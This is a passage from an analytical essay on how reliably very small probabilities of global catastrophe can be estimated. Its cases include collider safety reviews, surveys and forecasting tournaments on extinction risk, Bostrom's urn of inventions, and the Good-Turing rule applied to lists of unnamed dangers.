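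Other errors would invalidate the argument. Kent looked for such errors in 2000, playing devil's advocate. He pointed out that a strangelet in space meets mostly hydrogen. Absorbing hydrogen might make it harmless, while absorbing the heavier nuclei on Earth might let it grow. The supernova rate would then be no evidence that colliders are safe. He also questioned the claim that positively charged strangelets are safe. They would be safe in the wall of a collider, because they repel other nuclei, but in the Sun gravity would overcome the repulsion, and engineers might one day send reused detector parts there on a spacecraft.

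Kent argued that a bound on risk is no more trustworthy than the assumptions behind it. To claim a risk below one in a billion, physicists must be about that sure of every assumption they used, in an area where the theory is uncertain. Ord and colleagues formalised a similar argument eight years later. By then they had another example, because the collider had run for five years before anyone noticed that its safety review ignored the observation selection effect.

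### How the Brookhaven risks were stated

Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent (2003) objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this was wrong. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, running the collider for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

The first version of the Brookhaven review had worse mistakes. It described the bound as 10⁸ times stronger than safety required, although a risk 10⁸ times higher would be around 20% a year. It also described a bound of one in 10,000 on the destruction of the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Jaffe and colleagues removed these remarks after Kent complained, and the revised version does not specify an acceptable risk. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation, and in April 2003 its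 website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

Kent later guessed at how such able physicists had gone wrong. If a disaster at the collider were almost certain, cosmic rays ought to have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000). If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, which can look like overwhelming proof of safety, but it provides hardly any evidence against a one in 10,000 chance.

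All these figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be zero. Kent thinks it is zero if current theory is right, but he argues that anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. Dar and colleagues' bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. Multiplied by six billion people, that is 120 expected deaths, and no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The weakest bound in the revised Brookhaven review allows 60,000 expected deaths. Multiplying in this way is an ordinary method of comparing risks, although De Rújula called it "absurd" here, and most people would treat a gamble with everybody's lives as at least as bad as its average result.

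To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the loss of future generations also counts, and humanity might otherwise keep its present numbers for a billion years, the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Dar and colleagues' bound is two million times too weak to meet even the 10⁻¹⁵ limit.

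Some physicists and administrators considered a collider experiment acceptable if it was less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid impact, which means a risk below about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding one that people could easily avoid. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend it by pointing out that far more people die of old age.

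Kent's standard is very hard to meet if the argument about flaws is right. If every safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and nobody knows anything else about the danger, it would take five fully independent arguments to reach 10⁻¹⁵ and eight to reach 10⁻²². Kent answered the complaint that his limits were utopian by saying that nobody had yet tried hard to meet them. He also accepted that the benefits of research could be weighed against the risk, since the chance of a discovery that saves many lives, though small, might easily be larger than 10⁻¹⁵.

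Kent's own paper contained a simple calculation error. He had copied one of the Brookhaven bounds wrongly, doubling it. He corrected the figures in 2015 after the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried them. The error did not affect his conclusions.

### Several arguments at once

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) shows a better way to build a safety case, using the example of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Giddings and Mangano begin with the standard reasons for thinking that any black hole the collider made would vanish almost at once. They then assume these reasons are wrong and ask what would happen.

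A stable black hole from the collider would usually start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would make the same kind, and charged ones would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. The danger therefore comes from black holes that lose their charge, since those made by cosmic rays would pass straight through. But the process that would remove the charge depends on the same quantum principles as the process that makes black holes evaporate, so it would be odd if black holes lost their charge but didn't evaporate.

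Giddings and Mangano assume that this happens anyway. The collider can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions, and how fast they grow depends on the distance at which those dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, the small dense remnants of dead stars, that astronomers observe to be over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Because white dwarfs are far away, the selection effect does not apply to them.

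Ord and colleagues admire this structure because each argument covers some of the cases where the one before it might fail. How much this helps depends on whether the arguments could fail together. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If there is also a one in a thousand chance of a single mistake that ruins all three, the chance that all three fail rises to about one in a thousand. The evaporation and charge arguments both rest on quantum theory, and the same two people wrote the whole paper. The evidence from white dwarfs is more independent, but it still requires a model of how black holes slow down and grow inside a star.

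Giddings and Mangano concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability. Ord and colleagues calculated how low the probability would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability that the safety argument is wrong, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is wrong, has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is seriously wrong, the probability of disaster if this one is wrong has to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume a figure that low without a further argument, and said that the safety report should not be the last word.

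### Does the argument prove too much?

Ord and colleagues say the argument doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. No plausible mechanism links the pencil to a catastrophe, and keeping hold of it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Some physicists similarly joked that quantum mechanics gives the Large Hadron Collider a tiny chance of producing dragons that eat people. But the critics feared a specific mechanism suggested by published theories, not the tiny chance that quantum mechanics gives to any event.

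This answer works for pencils but less well for colliders. A collider has a possible mechanism for harm and a possible route to great benefit, as Kent accepted, and there is no reason for these to cancel exactly. We can use the formula to show that a risk is larger than stated, but not to show that it is too large to accept.

The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may be wrong. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that they are, in which case people should accept the experts' estimate of one in a billion. The resulting probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. This is still a hundred times the experts' estimate, so doubting the argument does little to restore confidence in tiny probabilities.

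A more serious difficulty is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. If the supernova argument fails, for instance, the theoretical case against killer strangelets still stands. Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions that would all have to hold, each of which they consider unlikely: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, a collision of heavy nuclei can make such a lump, and the lump's charge is negative. If each condition has a one in ten chance and they are independent, P(X|not A) is one in 10,000. Combined with a 0.3% chance that the supernova argument fails, that means about 1,800 expected deaths. If each has a one in a hundred chance, the figure is about 0.2 deaths. The formula gives no way to choose between these guesses, and the choice determines whether the experiment looks acceptable.

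The estimate also depends on what counts as a flaw. Retraction rates and dosing errors cover every kind of mistake, including many that leave the conclusion true, like the one in Kent's paper. If "not A" includes all of them, P(not A) may well be 1% or more, but P(X|not A) must be very small. If it includes only mistakes that leave the catastrophe a real possibility, P(X|not A) is larger and P(not A) is much smaller. It is easy to exaggerate the risk by taking the high value of each.

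### What a court could do

Judges can't check the physics of black holes, and Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, shows that cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve the problem, because estimates of the loss vary so widely. Posner had valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, using $50,000 a life. Johnson gets $30 quadrillion from a more usual figure of $5 million a life, and nearly $4 septillion by including the next five billion years. He also notes that American law generally awards no damages for death itself, which could make the figure zero.

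Johnson therefore wants courts to study the people who made the safety case. A judge would ask how new the theory is, how long the chain of reasoning is, whether the scientists' culture discourages doubt, and who gains if the experiment goes ahead. The answers would give a rough estimate of P(not A). Johnson applied these questions to the Large Hadron Collider and wrote that the result "looks unpromising for CERN", which runs the collider, but he took no position on whether a court should stop it. No court has ruled on the question, and a judge in Hawaii dismissed one lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction.

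*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports that all five members of the collider's safety group worked in CERN's theory division. CERN's chief scientific officer said that officials were told to call the probability of a disaster zero rather than very small. The reasons for confidence also kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but in 2001 theorists showed that this one might. In 2003 a CERN group relied on the argument that black holes would evaporate, which another physicist questioned a year later. Johnson suspects that CERN had settled on the answer first, but physicists may instead have been replacing weak arguments with stronger ones, as they should.

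Johnson would also compare what experts say about their own experiments with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, dismissed the black-hole risk, yet warned that bankers had ignored unlikely disasters and trusted experts with conflicts of interest. The comparison is partly fair, but her two views may still be consistent, because financial crises are common and no particle physics experiment has caused a planetary disaster.

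Evidence about the people who made a safety case can show that the case is unreliable without showing that the experiment is dangerous. Nearly every expert on a large experiment has some stake in it, so a court that treated a stake as grounds for an injunction would stop all such experiments. Independent checking seems more useful. Kent recommends appointing a second team to attack the safety case, as do Ord and colleagues, who think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

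### When there is no safety case

Giddings and Mangano spent nine months studying one possible danger from one machine. Nobody has done a similar analysis for the machines of a galactic civilisation, so there is no argument A to test, and P(X) can only be guessed directly. The history of scientific error is a reason to distrust very small calculated probabilities, but it is not a reason to raise that guess.

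Spontaneous vacuum decay is an exception, because physicists have calculated its rate. A lifetime of 10¹³⁹ years puts the chance of decay in the next billion years at about 10⁻¹³⁰. However, *Destroying the universe* gives a 20% chance that the Standard Model's prediction fails at the energies that matter. In that case the best limit comes from our own survival, and Thomas's figure of 4.5 billion years allows up to a 20% chance of decay in the next billion. Multiplying the two 20% figures gives a ceiling of roughly 4%. The real figure may be far lower, since the vacuum could easily be stable if the Standard Model is wrong, but a civilisation hoping to last a billion years can't rely on the 10⁻¹³⁰ estimate.

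There is a stronger case that collisions between two particles are safe, at least up to the energies that cosmic rays reach, because theory and the cosmic-ray record support it largely independently.

Safety cases also have to be redone as machines become more powerful. When Dar and colleagues applied their method to heavy nuclei at the Large Hadron Collider, where the energy would be 30 times higher than at Brookhaven, the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 50,000. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to re-examine the black-hole question for a proposed collider seven times as powerful as the present one.

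The same correction lowers probabilities that are very close to one. Suppose an argument makes it 99.9% certain that a galactic civilisation will eventually be destroyed, but has a 20% chance of being flawed. If the chance of destruction would be 10% without the argument, the overall probability is about 82%. Arguments about the distant future are usually much less secure than the safety case for a collider, so claims of near-certain doom need a larger correction.

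## Can anyone put a number on dangers that are unprecedented or not yet imagined?

When there is no safety case to check, people have to estimate a danger directly. Researchers have often tried this for human extinction, which has no precedent either. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded the ten available methods.

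| Method | How it works | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from general premises, like the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends a record of past events, or multiplies the chances of a few steps | Low | Low | High |
| Fault tree | Works backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it | Medium | Low | Medium |
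| Bayesian network | Does the same, but lets each failure change the chances of others | High to medium | High | Low |
| Adapted scientific model | Applies a large model, such as a climate model, to extreme cases | High | High | Very low |
| Individual judgement | Asks one informed person | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Expert survey | Averages many people's answers | Medium | Low | Medium |
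| Weighted survey | Gives more weight to people with better records | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion | Lets experts see each other's reasons and revise their answers | High to medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction market | Lets people bet on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium |

Extrapolation requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the feared one to show how often such events happen. Astronomers have one for asteroid impacts. If an event has never happened, researchers can divide it into steps that have happened and multiply their probabilities, but this multiplies the errors too. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that experiments on flu viruses would cause a pandemic, which would require a laboratory infection and then a failure to contain it. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

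Near misses can help us estimate a risk when the record is short. If a certain size of asteroid had a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there would be a 67% chance of no impacts in a century, but astronomers would probably see some pass close by. A near miss with vacuum decay is hard to picture, since a bubble too small to grow would presumably leave no trace.

The table of guesses behind the 25% estimate for vacuum decay is a simple fault tree. Readers can replace any guess they disagree with and recalculate the total. But a fault tree can include only failures somebody has thought of.

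Most of the remaining methods rely on opinion. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an argument. These included every source on AI. Averaging many opinions cancels out errors only if the errors are independent, which is unlikely in a small field where everyone reads the same books. Multiplying a group's average or median answers to two questions can also give a misleading result, as with the vacuum-decay survey.

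How experts are questioned also affects their answers. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, many said it could never happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and then what such a disease would have to be like. After that, all but one gave useful and fairly consistent answers, though they wouldn't let him quote them because they feared for their reputations.

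### Baum's reply

The risk analyst Seth Baum responded to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He pointed out that methods that give good results are harder to use than those that give poor ones. He also noted that a probability means little until someone specifies how bad an event must be to count. Beard and colleagues included the collapse of civilisation, whereas other researchers count only extinction, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Baum doubted that people always need a number, because a measure that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking however small the risk is.

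Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but thought researchers could easily do better on both counts. This is plausible, because their review found many estimates with no statement of reasoning or uncertainty, and adding one would have taken little effort. They suspected that researchers left these statements out to protect their reputations, since a clear argument is easier to attack.

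The two most rigorous kinds of model are not much help with galactic catastrophes, because no large scientific model of a galactic civilisation exists to adapt, and nobody knows enough about its parts to build a useful Bayesian network. Structured discussion is the best option left, and vacuum decay would be a good topic to try it on. In the Delphi technique, a facilitator collects anonymous answers with reasons, circulates a summary, and asks everyone to answer again. With a second round, the physicists who answered 0% because nature hadn't triggered decay would have had to consider methods that don't occur in nature. This would have shown whether their zeros depended on an oversight, even if it didn't produce agreement.

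### What people have estimated

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. According to the encyclopaedia article *Global catastrophic risk*, the median for human extinction from any cause was 19%. Superintelligent AI and weapons built by molecular nanotechnology ranked highest at 5% each, followed by all wars at 4% and engineered pandemics at 2%. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". People who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most experts are.

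If the listed dangers are independent, together they give about a 16% chance of extinction. The overall estimate was 19%, which leaves about three percentage points for everything else, including dangers nobody had named. But medians don't combine reliably, so this remainder may not reflect what any participant believed.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. He also assigns 1 in 30 to "unforeseen" dangers from human activity and 1 in 50 to "other" human-caused dangers that he doesn't list separately. Together, these two categories come to about 5%, nearly a third of his total.

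These figures are Ord's best judgement of the order of magnitude, not the output of a model, and he says that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen dangers, that means anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. His main argument for taking such dangers seriously is that scientists in 1930 who listed the existential risks of the coming century would have missed most of those in his book. He adds that people are discovering and creating new risks as fast as ever, and that humanity's power is still growing.

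This is a good argument that today's list is incomplete, but it doesn't establish a figure of 1 in 30. Nuclear weapons would have greatly surprised the scientists of 1930, yet Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000. Reaching his figure would take more than thirty surprises of that size, or one as dangerous as he considers engineered pandemics. The historical record can't show which is more likely, because nobody knows how dangerous the earlier surprises are. Views about known dangers also change quickly. Nanotechnology weapons ranked joint first in 2008, but twelve years later Ord's table didn't list them separately.

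The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a more careful attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, roughly half of them experts and half superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams for several months and could revise their answers. Because forecasts reaching to 2100 could not be scored for decades, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts and for persuading others.

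| Estimate | Method | Outcome | Any cause | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Informal poll | Extinction before 2100 | 19% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | One person's judgement | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Forecasts and debate | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Forecasts and debate | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% |

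Debate hardly narrowed the gap. According to the tournament's report, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants (quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). There was plenty of disagreement within the groups too. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. In a follow-up study, the organisers traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

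If the two groups had disagreed only because they knew different facts, months of discussion should have brought them closer together. It seems more likely that they started from different assumptions about how often dramatic predictions come true, and that no available evidence could settle who was right. In that case, averaging their estimates produces a compromise but adds no knowledge.

### How good are long-range forecasts?

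Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly soon. Beard and colleagues report that their accuracy fell significantly when they forecast more than 12 months ahead. It was unclear whether this was a weakness of the forecasters or whether the more distant future is harder to predict. Prediction market prices are similarly fairly reliable shortly before a question closes but biased when the event is far off. A market on human extinction has another problem, because people who correctly bet on extinction could not collect their winnings.

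A few long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked predictions that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Tetlock's team chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance. The results suggest that specialist knowledge can improve forecasts even 25 years ahead, but only on some questions, and it is hard to know in advance which ones.

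Forecasts of AI progress have been less encouraging. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In the tournament three years earlier, superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening so soon, and experts about 9%. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

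The superforecasters' larger mistake is a reason not to assume that their lower estimates of extinction are more accurate. But the experts' estimates could also be wrong, since someone can judge the speed of AI progress correctly and still be wrong about what powerful AI would do. A 25-year record is also very little evidence about galactic catastrophes, since a civilisation that lasts a million years would exist for 40,000 times as long.

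### Can anyone justify such a probability?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would believe them without seeing their evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability has to explain where the number came from, and they say there are only three known ways to do that.

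An inductive estimate relies on past cases, as an insurer's estimate of car accidents does. Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Writers have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these is much help in estimating how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A deductive estimate relies on a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts for a jewel, and he knows how many are left. Asteroid researchers can combine physics with data on thousands of small impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology will progress and how governments will respond.

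That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. A forecaster with a good enough record might not need to explain each estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in practice no record could show who is good at judging tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case she says 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, a standard measure based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

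This conclusion is too strong, because the figure of a trillion is based on the two forecasters answering different questions, so most of the difference in their scores comes from luck in which questions they get. If they answered the same questions, around 100,000 questions would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. Researchers would need even fewer if they deliberately collected questions about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right every time, the chance of that result would be only 5%.

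The main obstacle is finding 300 events that resemble a superintelligence killing everyone or a physicist destroying a galaxy. Showing that a forecaster exaggerates the risk of dam failures and bank runs would be weak evidence that they also exaggerate the risk of vacuum decay. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference classes is therefore stronger than their argument about scoring.

They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who enter the field already tend to believe that AI will transform the world, and forecasters often share a social circle with people who worry about extinction. Another scoring method, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens. They think this encourages an unsure forecaster to report the top of her range. Up to a point, though, the high answer is correct. A forecaster equally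 torn between 1% and one in a million should say about 0.5%, the average of the two. But a reader who sees only "0.5%" can't tell how unsure she was.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide anyway. A minister who refuses to restrict a technology has acted as if the risk were too low to justify restricting it, even if she never gave it a number. Stating the number at least lets other people criticise it. She also doesn't need to know the exact risk, only whether it is high enough to make a measure worthwhile.

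For example, suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and its downsides are as bad as losing 1,000 lives. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the measure is worth taking when the risk is above about one in 800,000. Both the AI experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are far above that, so it is worth taking on either estimate. If the downsides were as bad as losing ten million lives, the risk would have to be above 1.25%, and the measure would be worth taking on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

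Both groups may be wrong by far more than they differ from each other, as Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, so a policy that works across a wide range of estimates is better than one that depends on a particular figure. But a critic who rejects the cheap measure would have to believe that the risk is below one in 800,000, and that belief needs a justification too. Their argument is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

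### The urn of inventions

The tournament at least covered dangers that people could describe. For those that nobody can describe yet, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but it can't un-invent a technology once it has drawn one.

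Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history in which making a nuclear bomb takes only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, couldn't warn his colleagues without spreading the secret, and a ban on nuclear physics would make people wonder what the government was hiding. Sooner or later, any capable student could destroy a city. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, with constant police raids to enforce the ban.

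Under Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well short of extinction: the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

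Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **"Easy nukes"**: individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction.
- **"Safe first strike"**: powerful states can cause devastation and have strong reasons to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first will win.
- **"Worse global warming"**: huge numbers of people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating.
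- **"Surprising strangelets"**: a technology has a hidden danger, and people cause a disaster by accident.

Most physics accidents belong in the last group. Better policing wouldn't help much against them, because everyone involved might be careful and well-meaning. Somebody would have to notice the danger before anyone ran the experiment.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. This seems right, since such confidence would require knowledge of every important invention still to come. But his view is consistent with almost any probability that isn't close to zero.

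He also writes that humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck, but that would be true only if the urn contained some black balls within easy reach. A rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next ball is black after n draws without one. After 10,000 inventions, that would be about one in 10,000. But the rule assumes that all draws are alike, and most past inventions were far too weak to be black balls, so humanity's clean record is weak evidence about future ones. The selection effect weakens it further.

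The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, adds an alternative, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which says that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is. He sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses.

Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to control. Intuition is a poor guide to whether any exist. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry, said as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Destruction also doesn't seem to be inherently expensive. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity. The first nuclear weapons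 were very expensive because of other difficulties, and he sees no obvious reason why there couldn't have been an easier way to make them.

To show how a civilisation could overlook such a recipe, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would have no experience of fire. But somebody who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the grains alight, and the burning magnesium would pull oxygen out of the carbon dioxide and spread the fire across the planet. The idea would sound absurd until chemists understood the reaction, after which anyone could start the fire.

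The example shows that a recipe for ruin can obey the laws of physics and still be a complete surprise. However, magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide once it is hot enough, so a meteorite or lightning might have set fire to the deserts long before any chemists evolved. Intelligent life would then be unlikely to appear on such a planet.

Nielsen answers this kind of objection with a hypothetical form of water that turns all the water it touches into more of itself. The fact that such water hasn't already formed by chance and killed us doesn't show that it's impossible, because water molecules can arrange themselves in far too many ways for chance to try more than a tiny fraction. If each of 100 molecules could take just ten positions, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements. A person who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous ones. The same is true of the Higgs bosons that would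 have to arrive in step to start vacuum decay.

He also observes that whether a recipe works depends on the state of the world as well as on physics. A virus that would cause a pandemic in one population may be harmless in another whose immune systems recognise it. This is a problem for the urn metaphor, because the colour of a ball can change depending on which balls people have already drawn. A weapon that would have been a black ball in one century could be a grey one in the next if somebody has invented a defence in between. The danger therefore depends on the order of inventions as much as on the contents of the urn, and nobody can estimate it just by guessing how many black balls the urn holds.

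### Counting the dangers nobody has named

Stone tried to estimate how many galactic dangers are missing from his list. The list was too short to show a trend, so he instead compiled 100 cosmic threats, meaning anything from space that could destroy the Earth, and plotted how many of them scientists had discovered in each decade. The rate of discovery seemed to have passed its peak, which he took as a sign of diminishing returns. He said the same graph would have looked much more worrying in 1980.

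He still assumed he had named less than half of the galactic dangers. He wrote that asking a doctoral student to list them today might be like asking an ancient Roman how AI could bring down a modern civilisation. He also thought the rate of discovery could rise again if AI became far more intelligent.

If anything, the graph suggests that more than half of the threats are known, because it is past its peak, and half of all discoveries have happened by the peak when they follow a symmetrical bell curve. But a curve can rise again after a peak. American oil production peaked in 1970 and fell for decades, then passed its old record in 2018 after drillers learned to extract oil from shale. The number of discoveries per decade also depends on how many scientists are looking and what instruments they have. And Stone's cosmic threats are mostly natural objects and events, while the dangers he fears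 most would come from technology. His "less than half" is better read as advice to be cautious than as an estimate.

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate what a search has missed. The Good-Turing rule says that the chance that the next find is of a new kind is about

n₁/N,

where N is the total number of finds and n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. Suppose a naturalist catches 200 butterflies, and 20 of the species appear only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20/200, or 10%.

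Somebody who had seen all but one of the 200 butterflies would find the last one new only if it was the sole member of its species in the collection. That is true of 20 of the 200, so a butterfly picked at random had a 10% chance of being new, and the next one caught should have about the same chance.

The rule gives a useless answer when applied directly to Stone's list. Each of the 100 threats appears once, so n₁ and N are both 100, and the rule gives a probability of 1 that the next threat will be new. It gives this answer because a list leaves out repeats. A naturalist who recorded only the first butterfly of each species would get the same result, even after catching every species on the island.

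A researcher could get repeats by comparing lists from different people. If two people each named ten dangers and five were on both lists, the first person found half of the second person's dangers. If that share holds for all dangers, the first person's ten are about half of the total, so there are about 20. Together the two people named 15, which leaves about five that neither named.

The overlap between two lists of dangers can help estimate how many are missing from both, but only if the lists are independent. Bostrom's 2002 paper and Stone's essay both name strange matter and vacuum decay, but Stone quotes Bostrom on vacuum decay, so the overlap is partly due to Stone having read Bostrom. Copying increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missing dangers too low. The lists also leave things out for different reasons. Bostrom includes a black hole that swallows the Earth, while Stone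 leaves it off his galactic list because the damage would be local. Counting it as a danger Stone had missed would make the estimated total too high.

Even with independent lists, imag
ined dangers differ from caught butterflies in two ways. Several of the dangers on Stone's list may be physically impossible, whereas every butterfly caught is real. A naturalist is also more likely to catch a common species than a rare one, so the catch is evidence about the island's butterflies. People are most likely to imagine dangers that resemble known science or make a good story, and neither has much to do with how likely the dangers are. The rule would then measure how far people have exhausted their shared ideas, and if a community of writers kept repeating the same six dangers, they would seem to have found nearly all of them.

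The rule also estimates the chance that the next find will be new, not the share of kinds still missing. A 10% chance that the next butterfly is new could mean that the island has ten more species or ten thousand very rare ones. Stone's guess that he has named less than half is about the number of kinds, which is much harder to estimate. Neither figure measures how likely any of the missing dangers is to happen.

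Better sampling could solve part of this. Researchers could ask physicists who haven't read the literature to list dangers independently, remove those that known physics rules out, and count how often the rest recur across lists. That might give a fair idea of how many dangers today's physicists could still think of, but not of dangers that depend on undiscovered physics.

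## Do small chances add up to near-certain ruin across a galaxy?

Nobody knows how many galactic dangers are missing from Stone's list, but his case for pessimism requires only one real danger that a single star system could set off and nobody could then stop. In a big enough civilisation, somebody would eventually set it off. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog called this the vulnerable universe hypothesis, after Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a civilisation of many independent star systems will almost certainly perish because of something one of them does.

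Stone thinks ruin is inevitable because there would be a great many star systems, all making their own decisions and all powerful enough to cause the disaster. If any of these assumptions is false, the danger shrinks.

### Does settling space make humanity safer?

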